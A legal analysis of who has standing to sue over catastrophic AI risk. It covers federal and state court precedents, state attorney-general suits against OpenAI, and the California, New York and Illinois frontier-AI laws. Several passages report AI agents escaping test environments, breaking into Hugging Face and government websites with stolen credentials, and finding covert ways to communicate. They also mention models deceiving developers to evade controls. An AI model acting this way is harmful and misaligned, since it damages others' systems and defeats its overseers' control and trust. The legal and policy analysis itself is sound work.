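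The nearest thing to a precedent for suing over a risk to the whole planet is *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the same Honolulu court that later heard Hunt's case. They wanted to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the planet. American agencies had contributed $531 million to the project, and the two men argued that this required an environmental study. The trial judge dismissed the case because the contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal project. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It held that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury, and that the American government's failure to produce an environmental study could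 not cause "destruction of the earth", because a European organisation had built the collider and the United States had no control over it.

A claimant in an AI case could fairly object to the comparison. Physicists had examined the black-hole theory and rejected it, partly because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without ill effect, whereas some of the people building AI are themselves warning of its dangers. The AI companies are also American, so Congress could regulate them. But the Ninth Circuit treated a danger that nobody had yet experienced as speculation, without assessing the quality of the science. A judge who takes the same approach to AI will give little attention to whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10.

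### Who suffered an injury in 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave at least one possible claimant an injury that it could show without relying on the probability of future harm. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in, then repair and secure its computers. If it sued OpenAI for its losses, standing would be easier to establish than the rest of its case.

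A suit against the Commerce Department would be harder. The APA does not allow claims for money, so Hugging Face would have to ask for an order about future conduct. Past harm does not establish a right to such an order. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

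Hugging Face has a stronger argument than Lyons had that it will be harmed again. It stores AI models and the material that developers use to test them, which makes it an obvious target, and other incidents have followed the one in July. Boston 25 News reported in November that AI agents had hacked government websites as well as companies. The department would cite an OpenAI spokesman's statement to the Associated Press that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the July incident. A judge might conclude that a second intrusion is now less likely.

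Hugging Face also has a helpful precedent in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Farmers who grew ordinary alfalfa objected when the Agriculture Department stopped regulating a genetically engineered variety, because bees could carry its pollen into their fields. The Supreme Court held that they had standing even if no pollen ever arrived, because the risk was substantial and they already had to test their crops and take precautions. If Hugging Face now pays for defences against runaway AI agents, it resembles those farmers more than the travellers in *Clapper*, because it has already suffered an intrusion.

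It would still need to petition for the right kind of rule. A reporting rule like the resident's would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment, but a rule on how developers must isolate and monitor models during development might have. That rule would have to cover internal testing as well as the training run itself, and the department would need authority to issue it.

Other people's injuries are less useful for establishing standing. If the agents copied customers' private data, a customer could probably sue over that disclosure, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that the risk of disclosure alone does not support a claim for damages. The case concerned 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals, and only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses had standing to seek damages over the false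 alerts. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death have suffered a terrible harm, but it came from a product already on the market, and they would have to show that a rule on training runs would protect them from something similar. Because the intrusion did not happen to the resident of Ohio, it gives her only better evidence that the danger exists.

An AI company may not want to ask for AI regulation itself. A trade association to which Hugging Face belonged could sue on its behalf, if the company agreed to be named in the complaint.

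### Suing the developers in a state court

The three-part test comes from Article III of the Constitution, which applies only to federal courts. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development* (Public Citizen, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

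Such an order would stop the next generation of frontier training runs, which is far more than the resident could get from the Commerce Department. It would also be awkward to obey, because a developer cannot be sure before training a model how capable it will be.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A claimant usually shows that a practice is unlawful by identifying another law that it breaks. According to Athrappully, the non-profits argue that the companies violate California's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the complaint lists the pursuit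 of superintelligence and self-improving AI among the unlawful practices. No defendant had filed a response when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. California's voters ended that after some lawyers had used the law to pressure small businesses into settlements. Private claimants must now have "suffered injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. According to Boston 25 News, the non-profits say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models.

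*Hippocratic Medicine* would be a direct obstacle to that claim in federal court, but *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) supports it in California. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, spent at least 200 hours of staff time advising its members and responding to the policy. The state's supreme court held unanimously that this staff time counted as lost money or property. Under the ruling, an organisation can sue if a practice threatens its genuine, pre-existing mission and it spent resources to counter that threat rather than to prepare the lawsuit.

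The four plaintiffs may not do equally well under that rule. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so it can plausibly say that a fight over runaway AI agents takes staff away from its usual work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about advanced AI, so the companies will ask what other work its staff would have been doing.

The companies also have a better argument. The words "injury in fact" in the California law come from federal law, and the *Aetna* decision drew partly on federal cases about organisations that divert resources. A year later, the US Supreme Court read those cases narrowly in *Hippocratic Medicine*. The companies can say that California should narrow its rule to match. The non-profits can answer that the California Supreme Court was interpreting a state statute, that it set its own limits on when diverted resources count as an injury, and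 that a trial judge in San Francisco must follow its decision until it changes the rule. For now the non-profits have the stronger argument, at least in the trial court.

Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies. A federal judge who found that the plaintiffs lacked standing under Article III would normally have to send the case back to state court in San Francisco instead of dismissing it. Hunt could also have started in state court, because his claims rested on Hawaii law. The Hawaii decisions on expertise that did not help him before Judge Otake would at least have been relevant there.

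Standing only allows the non-profits to bring their case, and they must still prove it. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, told Common Dreams that the companies create a public nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose a catastrophic risk. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported that OpenAI rejected the same idea in the Hawaii case, arguing that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. Judges have traditionally been reluctant to forbid a nuisance that has not happened yet unless they think it highly probable. The plaintiffs will therefore have to argue about the likelihood of a catastrophe after all, although they can also rely on the intrusions that have already happened and on the companies' own statements. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission,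 the stock-market regulator, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from an AI catastrophe.

Another limit of suing in state court is that the resident can sue only the companies there. The federal government has agreed to suits under the APA only in federal courts, so a California judge cannot order the Commerce Department to write a rule, or even to answer the resident's petition.

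## Showing that a state may sue

The Ohio resident could also ask her state to bring the case. A state has its own lawyers, and it owns land, buildings and computer systems that AI might damage. In 2007 Massachusetts persuaded the Supreme Court to hear a claim about climate change, a risk it shared with the whole planet. A state that wanted federal action on AI would start from that decision, though later cases have narrowed the right to sue that it seemed to give states.

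### The interests a state can sue over

In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of turning away Puerto Rican workers in favour of Jamaicans. The Supreme Court held that Puerto Rico could sue, and explained which interests a state or territory can go to court to protect.

A state can sue over its property and budget, much as a private owner can. It can also sue to protect its power to make and enforce law, for example when federal officials claim that one of its statutes has no effect. Finally, it can sue to protect its residents' general health and prosperity, which is called a *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") suit. In such a suit, the state needs a stake beyond that of the particular people who were harmed. Puerto Rico had one because discrimination against its workers affected the whole population, even though the growers accused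 of it had only a few hundred jobs to fill.

A fear that AI will harm the people of Ohio fits *parens patriae* best. But a state can normally bring that kind of suit only against a company or another state. The Supreme Court ruled it out against the federal government in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), a challenge to a law that offered states money to reduce deaths among mothers and infants. Massachusetts objected that the programme intruded on its powers and taxed its citizens to pay for it. The Court replied that the state could decline the money. It added that the taxpayers were also citizens of the United States, and that the federal government, not the state, represented them in their dealings with it.

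The Court applied the rule again in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). Texas argued that a federal law discriminated by race because it gave Native American families preference in the placement of Native American children. Texas could not make that argument for its residents, so it said the law forced the state to break a promise to treat them all alike. Justice Barrett called this a thinly veiled attempt to get around the limits on *parens patriae*. Texas also cited the costs of keeping records and notifying tribes, but it would have owed those costs even if the Court had struck down the preferences.

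The rule against *parens patriae* suits may have an exception. In its 2007 climate decision, the Court said that *Mellon* stops a state from protecting its citizens against a federal law, but not from asserting its own rights under one. Ohio could argue that it wants the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, not to shield anyone from it. But Ohio would have difficulty identifying a right of its own in that Act. *Brackeen* also states the rule without that exception, so a careful lawyer would plead a harm to the state itself.

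### Why Massachusetts could sue the EPA

Twelve states joined the challenge to the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Ten others, including Ohio, supported the agency. Only one claimant needed standing for the whole case to proceed, and the majority concentrated on Massachusetts.

Massachusetts's injury was lost coastline. According to the evidence that Justice Stevens accepted, warming had raised global sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and the sea had begun to cover the state's coastal land. The state owned much of that land, and repairs alone might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The injury still counted even though other coasts were shrinking as well.

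The Clean Air Act also gave Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the EPA's refusal in court, which relaxed the tests of immediacy and redressability.

Stevens then introduced a new idea, that Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" when the U.S. Supreme Court judged its standing, because of the procedural right and the state's stake in its territory. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to cut its emissions or sign a treaty with India, and federal law may override the state's own rules on exhaust fumes. The Court reasoned that these powers now belong to the federal government, and that Congress had ordered the EPA to protect Massachusetts, among others, by setting standards. Stevens relied on *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), in which Georgia had sued to stop fumes from smelters across the border.

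He never explained how much weight he gave the solicitude. The opinion then finds injury, causation and redressability in the usual way, so a reader can take the phrase as essential to the result or as unnecessary to it.

The EPA argued that regulating new American cars would make no real difference, since growing emissions from China and India would outweigh any reduction. Stevens answered that American transport had produced more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, about 6 per cent of the world total. He wrote that agencies usually deal with large problems in stages, and that a claimant does not have to show that a court order would solve the whole problem. It was enough that regulation would slow or reduce the warming.

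Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by three other justices. He found no basis for special solicitude in the earlier cases. *Tennessee Copper* was about the remedies open to a state that was already properly in court, and the Clean Air Act gave private petitioners the same right to sue as states. He wrote that only one bare assertion in 43 declarations supported the claim that Massachusetts had already lost land. The forecast of future losses assumed that the sea would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the model used to map the coast had an average error of about 30 centimetres. New American cars also accounted for only a fraction of the 6 per cent, and he objected that the majority's reasoning would let Massachusetts sue over any contribution to warming, however small.

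Roberts's argument about the maps was stronger than Stevens's. His last point is less convincing, because if every contributor to a harm can say that its share is too small to matter, nobody can sue over a harm with many causes. Stevens could also rely on the fact that the EPA did not dispute the link between greenhouse gases and warming. The Commerce Department has not conceded a similar link between training runs and catastrophe.

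### How later cases narrowed the decision

*United States v. Texas* (2023) is the most serious obstacle for a state suing over inaction. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to focus on arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border-crossers. Texas and Louisiana pointed to statutes under which officers "shall" arrest many other people. A trial judge found that the policy would cost the states money for prisons, health care and schools.

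Eight justices voted against the states. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, agreed that spending money is an injury. But he found no precedent for a court ordering the executive to make more arrests, and he applied an old rule that nobody has a legally recognised interest in the prosecution of someone else. He added in a footnote that federal policies often have indirect effects on state budgets, and that a claim based only on such effects is weaker. The government will cite that footnote against a state that sues because a missing AI rule has raised its cyber defence costs.

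In another footnote, Kavanaugh distinguished the Massachusetts case because it concerned the denial of a petition for rulemaking that a statute had authorised, whereas Texas was challenging an enforcement decision. This gives Ohio a second reason, besides *Chaney*, to petition for a general rule instead of complaining that Commerce has failed to pursue OpenAI.

Kavanaugh did not apply special solicitude to Texas. Justice Gorsuch noted this and advised lower courts to "leave that idea on the shelf". *What's Left Standing of Special Solicitude for States After U.S. v. Texas?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, concluded that the decision may have left the 2007 standing ruling "on life support". Crocker (2024), a law professor writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, studied how appeals courts had used the doctrine and argued that it was never very special.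 If she is right, states have lost less than the post suggests. Either way, Ohio would be unwise to file a complaint that depends on a judge treating its claim to standing more leniently because it is a state.

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), decided a week after the Texas case, a state won without any such credit. Six states challenged President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The Court found that Missouri could sue because a loan-servicing body that the state created and controlled would lose around $44 million a year in fees. The three dissenters objected that this body was a separate corporation and could have sued for itself. The majority's reasoning could help a state in an AI case, because many of the computers that agents might break into belong to public universities, hospitals and similar bodies. Their losses would count as the state's if the state created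 them, supervises them and uses them to do its work. It might be harder for a state to claim the losses of a city or a school board.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how standing can fail when a private company, rather than the government, directly causes the harm. Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Six justices held that none of them had standing. The companies had often made their own decisions, sometimes before officials contacted them, and the claimants had not linked particular removals to particular acts of pressure or shown that pressure was likely to cause more removals. The states also claimed an interest in hearing what their citizens said online, but the Court rejected this as another *parens patriae* claim.

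Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked the Court to narrow state standing more broadly, but Just Security pointed out that neither had succeeded. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), for instance, the Court left open whether states could sue over their residents' right to birthright citizenship, though Justice Alito warned judges not to be lax about standing in such cases.

The government did better in a 2026 case about postal voting. According to CyberScoop, California and 23 other states had challenged an order under which the Postal Service would help compile lists of citizens in each state. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government was likely to win on both standing, which requires a concrete and imminent harm, and ripeness, which stops courts from deciding disputes too early. CyberScoop called this a dismissal, but the Court was ruling only on emergency relief. The 24 states could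 not overcome the objection that the harm had not happened yet, and a state suing over future AI models would face the same objection.

### Three ways for a state to plead its case

Suppose Ohio petitions the Commerce Department for two rules. One is the resident's rule on reporting large training runs, and the other would require developers to isolate and monitor their models during development. The department refuses both, and Ohio sues in federal court.

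Ohio would have a weaker case for standing than Massachusetts did. The Defense Production Act contains no special right to challenge a refusal, so Ohio would have to rely on the APA's general provision for people harmed by an agency. One federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted the APA as a substitute in *Texas v. United States* (2015), but the Supreme Court never has. Ohio also still has its powers over AI, whereas Massachusetts had given up its powers over car exhaust. States can still pass their own laws about AI developers, and a few have.

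**The cost of AI-enabled attacks.** Ohio could plead that criminals now use frontier models to attack it, forcing it to spend more on defence. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to add a citizenship question to the census, would help Ohio. The Supreme Court held that states could sue because some households would predictably refuse to answer and the states would lose federal money. It did not matter that refusing to answer was illegal. By the same reasoning, a criminal's decision to misuse a model does not automatically break the link between the missing rule and the harm.

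A state would struggle to prove that AI models raised its cybersecurity costs, because states were paying to repair hacked computers long before anyone trained a frontier model. If Ohio's cyber defence costs rose from $30 million to $40 million, Ohio would have to show how much of the extra $10 million came from attacks that used models covered by the proposed rule, and how much the rule would have saved. Costs that the state would have paid anyway do not count, and Texas's argument from such costs failed in *Brackeen*. A state also cannot create standing by spending money on a danger that is still too uncertain. The best evidence would be a series of investigated attacks in which experts identified the model and could explain what it did that an ordinary hacking tool could not.

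**Intrusion into the state's own systems** is the strongest of the three. Ohio owns its servers just as Massachusetts owned the coastline, and a break-in is a concrete injury that doesn't depend on an estimate of future danger. If the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a developer's test environment, the causal link between the missing rule and the injury is also shorter, because no criminal independently chose to break in.

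Such incidents do happen. Florida's lawyers say that OpenAI's systems hacked into outside servers and infiltrated government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* mentions unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. But there seems to be no public report of an escaped agent getting into an American state's computer system, so no state yet seems able to make the strongest pleading.

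A state that did find an intruder would need access logs showing what the agent reached and when, along with repair bills and records of staff hours. It would also need evidence tying the agent to a particular developer and model. That may be hard to get if the developer itself did not notice the escape, so the state should demand the developer's records early. Finally, an engineer would have to testify that a safeguard in the proposed rule, such as a block on outside connections, would probably have stopped this intrusion. Ohio should therefore ask for the isolation rule as well as the reporting rule.

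Last, the state, like Hugging Face, must show that another intrusion is likely. Two or three intrusions within a year would be strong evidence of this, as would evidence that the developer's agents keep probing government sites generally. If the developer claimed to have improved its safeguards, the state would want an independent expert who had examined them.

The 2007 ruling on partial remedies helps a state because a few American companies train a large share of the most capable models. A rule that covered only those companies would still remove much of this risk, even if foreign developers did nothing.

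**Loss of power to legislate.** Courts generally accept that a state has standing when a federal measure displaces, or preempts, its law. President Trump has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when he issued an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). The order also set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

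But preemption is the wrong harm for this lawsuit, because Ohio can still legislate when the Commerce Department refuses to make a rule. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself either. If Congress or an agency did override Ohio's law, Ohio could go to court, but it would be challenging something the government had done, and winning would restore Ohio's own law without producing a federal rule on training runs.

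This pleading would become much more useful if Congress barred states from regulating frontier training and gave the job to Commerce, and Commerce then did nothing. The states would have given up the power to protect themselves in exchange for federal protection that never came, which is roughly the position Justice Stevens described in 2007. Special solicitude might then be worth invoking, but a state would be wise to plead an intrusion as well, since a majority of the present Court may not favor the doctrine at all.

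### What states have done so far

On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general (chief lawyers) of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to the leaders of Congress to demand "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) gives the number of states as 23, but its list names 24. The total of 26 signatories matches the count in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Ohio's attorney general did not sign.

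In the letter, the attorneys general cite the Hugging Face incident and ask for federal oversight of safety testing and for international cooperation on the pace of development. According to the Minnesota office, they also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone and to let them enforce any federal ones. This last request matters most for standing. If a federal statute authorised states to sue developers, they would not have to argue that an agency's inaction had harmed them, at least where they could show some harm from the developer.

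The letter has no legal effect. Congress has no duty to reply, and the attorneys general did not send it to an agency as a petition for rulemaking. It could hurt a signatory that later sued the Commerce Department, because the department would quote it as evidence that the states thought new legislation was necessary. The states could answer that the letter asks for a complete system of regulation, and that existing law already allows something smaller, such as a reporting rule.

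Florida did not sign the letter. It had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and Florida seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Most of the complaint concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. Florida sued after reviewing the chat logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025.

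OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised questions of federal law because it referred to a federal children's privacy statute. Florida replied that all its claims rested on state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). By mid-September, Judge Aileen Cannon had sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). She wrote that the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction.

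Two weeks later, on 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, turned the case towards training with a 39-page motion. He asked the state court to bar OpenAI, until the case is over, from developing any new AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval. He also asked the court to close ChatGPT to minors in Florida, among other restrictions. The motion relies heavily on the industry's own warnings. AI companies say that they cannot slow down unless governments make them, and Uthmeier concludes in the motion that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

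OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, so it can argue that no emergency exists. Florida responds that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas if the motion were granted, OpenAI would have to satisfy an outsider before resuming. An OpenAI spokesman said the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

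Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. A private claimant would normally also have to prove that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm, but Uthmeier says Florida's consumer law excuses the state from this when enforcing a statute that provides for injunctions. If the judge agrees, Florida can avoid much of the debate about how likely a catastrophe is. It would still have to explain how training a model that nobody has yet sold or advertised counts as a deceptive or unfair practice against consumers. The parts of the motion about minors and marketing fit the statute far better.

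The order might also apply only within Florida. Tom's Hardware notes that the law describes such an injunction as "effective throughout the state" and doubts that it could control development elsewhere. That reading is plausible, but the phrase may only mean that one county judge's order applies in every other county. A court with authority over a company can often tell it what to do in another state, but a Florida judge would hesitate to use a consumer law to decide what engineers in San Francisco may build. No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December.

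Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). The suits accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans. Of the eight, only Arizona had also signed the September letter, so at least 32 states had either signed it or sued OpenAI by the end of October.

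The complaints also cover how OpenAI develops its models. In its filing, Kansas describes agents that went online without permission, hacked into other companies and found ways to communicate that people were not supposed to detect (quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company shows that the models are aligned with human values (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

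A judge would probably struggle to apply that condition. An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know when it is violating the order, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, and people disagree about which values it should be aligned with. Florida's condition is easier to check, because an outside evaluator either has or has not approved a model, but someone would still have to choose the evaluator and decide what it should look for.

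### Why states have sued developers

No state seems to have petitioned the Commerce Department for a rule on training runs or sued over a refusal. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, gave one reason for going after OpenAI directly when he said "We are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation. Politics probably matters too, since most of the attorneys general in these suits belong to the President's party and might not want to sue his administration. But a state led by either party would have good legal reasons to make the same choice.

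The main advantage of a state suing a company under its own consumer laws is that standing is largely not a problem. These laws name the attorney general as an enforcer, so he does not have to show that the state itself lost anything, whereas the four non-profits suing in San Francisco must show a loss of their own. *Mellon* does not bar these suits, because it protects only the federal government, and a state may sue a company on behalf of its residents. Companies also find it hard to move these cases to federal court. A defendant can often do so when the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore needed a federal question in Florida's complaint and did not find one.

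State courts can also grant more relief. A claimant who wins against the Commerce Department may get only another refusal with better reasons, whereas one who wins against OpenAI in state court can get money and an order directed at the company that trains the models.

The evidence is also easier to use in a suit against Altman than in one against Commerce. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Florida can use that statement against him as a defendant's own admission. In a suit against Commerce, it would only be an outsider's opinion, which officials could weigh against others and reject.

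However, each state gets, at best, an order against one company under its own law. OpenAI has said that it wants policies for the whole industry, not just one company, according to Tom's Hardware. That argument serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it has some merit. Judges in nine states could each set different conditions for OpenAI's next model while its competitors kept training. A federal rule would bind all the companies, but a state that wants one has to ask for it, then wait for an intrusion or something like it before it can safely sue over the response.

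## US laws that require developers to report training runs

The reporting rule that the Ohio resident wants from the Commerce Department closely resembles one the department drafted in 2024 and never finished. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that bind frontier developers directly, so nobody has to sue an agency to bring them into effect. But none of these laws requires a developer to tell anyone that a training run has begun.

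### The federal reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. On 26 January 2024, Commerce used its information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act to send likely developers a compulsory survey. On 11 September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

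Under the proposal, American companies, and anyone else in the United States, would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security of any training run above 10^26 operations. They would have emailed a notice each quarter covering runs planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover how the training process was protected against sophisticated attackers, who owned the model's weights and how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report their clusters.

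The bureau thought that at most 15 companies met the thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. The Defense Production Act would have kept their answers from the public unless the President decided that secrecy would harm national defence.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. The proposal was still unfinished in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. Commerce never issued a final rule and does not seem to have published a formal withdrawal. The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports but not Commerce's power to collect them, which comes from the Act and a separate 2012 order. If Congress keeps the Act in force, the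 department could revive the proposal at any time.

A court challenge to Commerce's abandonment of the proposed rule would probably fail. Courts review formal withdrawals of proposed rules. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Department of Labor* (2004), the agency had published its decision to withdraw a proposal on air quality in mines, and the D.C. Circuit found that the government had not adequately explained it. Without a published withdrawal, a claimant would have to challenge Commerce's inaction as an unlawful delay, which *Norton* rules out because no statute requires the rule. If Commerce did publish a withdrawal, it could explain that the President had cancelled the order behind the proposal. A judge would almost certainly accept that explanation because the statute is so permissive.

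The resident is better off with her own petition. If Commerce objects that a register of training runs has little to do with defence, she can quote its 2024 proposal. There, Commerce said the government needed the reports to find out whether models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether attackers could disable them, and whether foreign adversaries could use them to develop weapons.

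### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold.

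Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would not have those duties, however big its training run.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. When the company releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to test it does not count as a release.

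Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the Act defines as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test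 designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. No public account seems to mention a death or losses near $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. Kansas's complaint somewhat supports applying it because it describes agents finding ways to communicate without people noticing.

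Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents for the governor and legislature, with the details anonymised and combined.

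Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a small developer that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no penalty under it. A large developer can also be penalized for not following its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as possible there.

### New York's RAISE Act

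Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law has the same thresholds, definition of an incident and most of the same duties as California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

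The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes close to covering training itself. Under the Act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. A developer without a current statement may owe $1,000 a day.

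The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials, although the requirement resembles a licence to train. The Act does not require developers to report the size, date or location of any run. But it allows the office to require more information and to consider further reporting rules, so the office could probably ask for notice of planned training runs without new legislation. The office is therefore a more promising place than the Commerce Department to request the resident's rule, although the Act does not oblige it to agree.

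The Act applies only to models that someone develops, releases or operates at least partly in New York. It might not cover a training run in Texas controlled by engineers in San Francisco until somebody used the model in New York. The Act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the Daily Herald reported that only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it.

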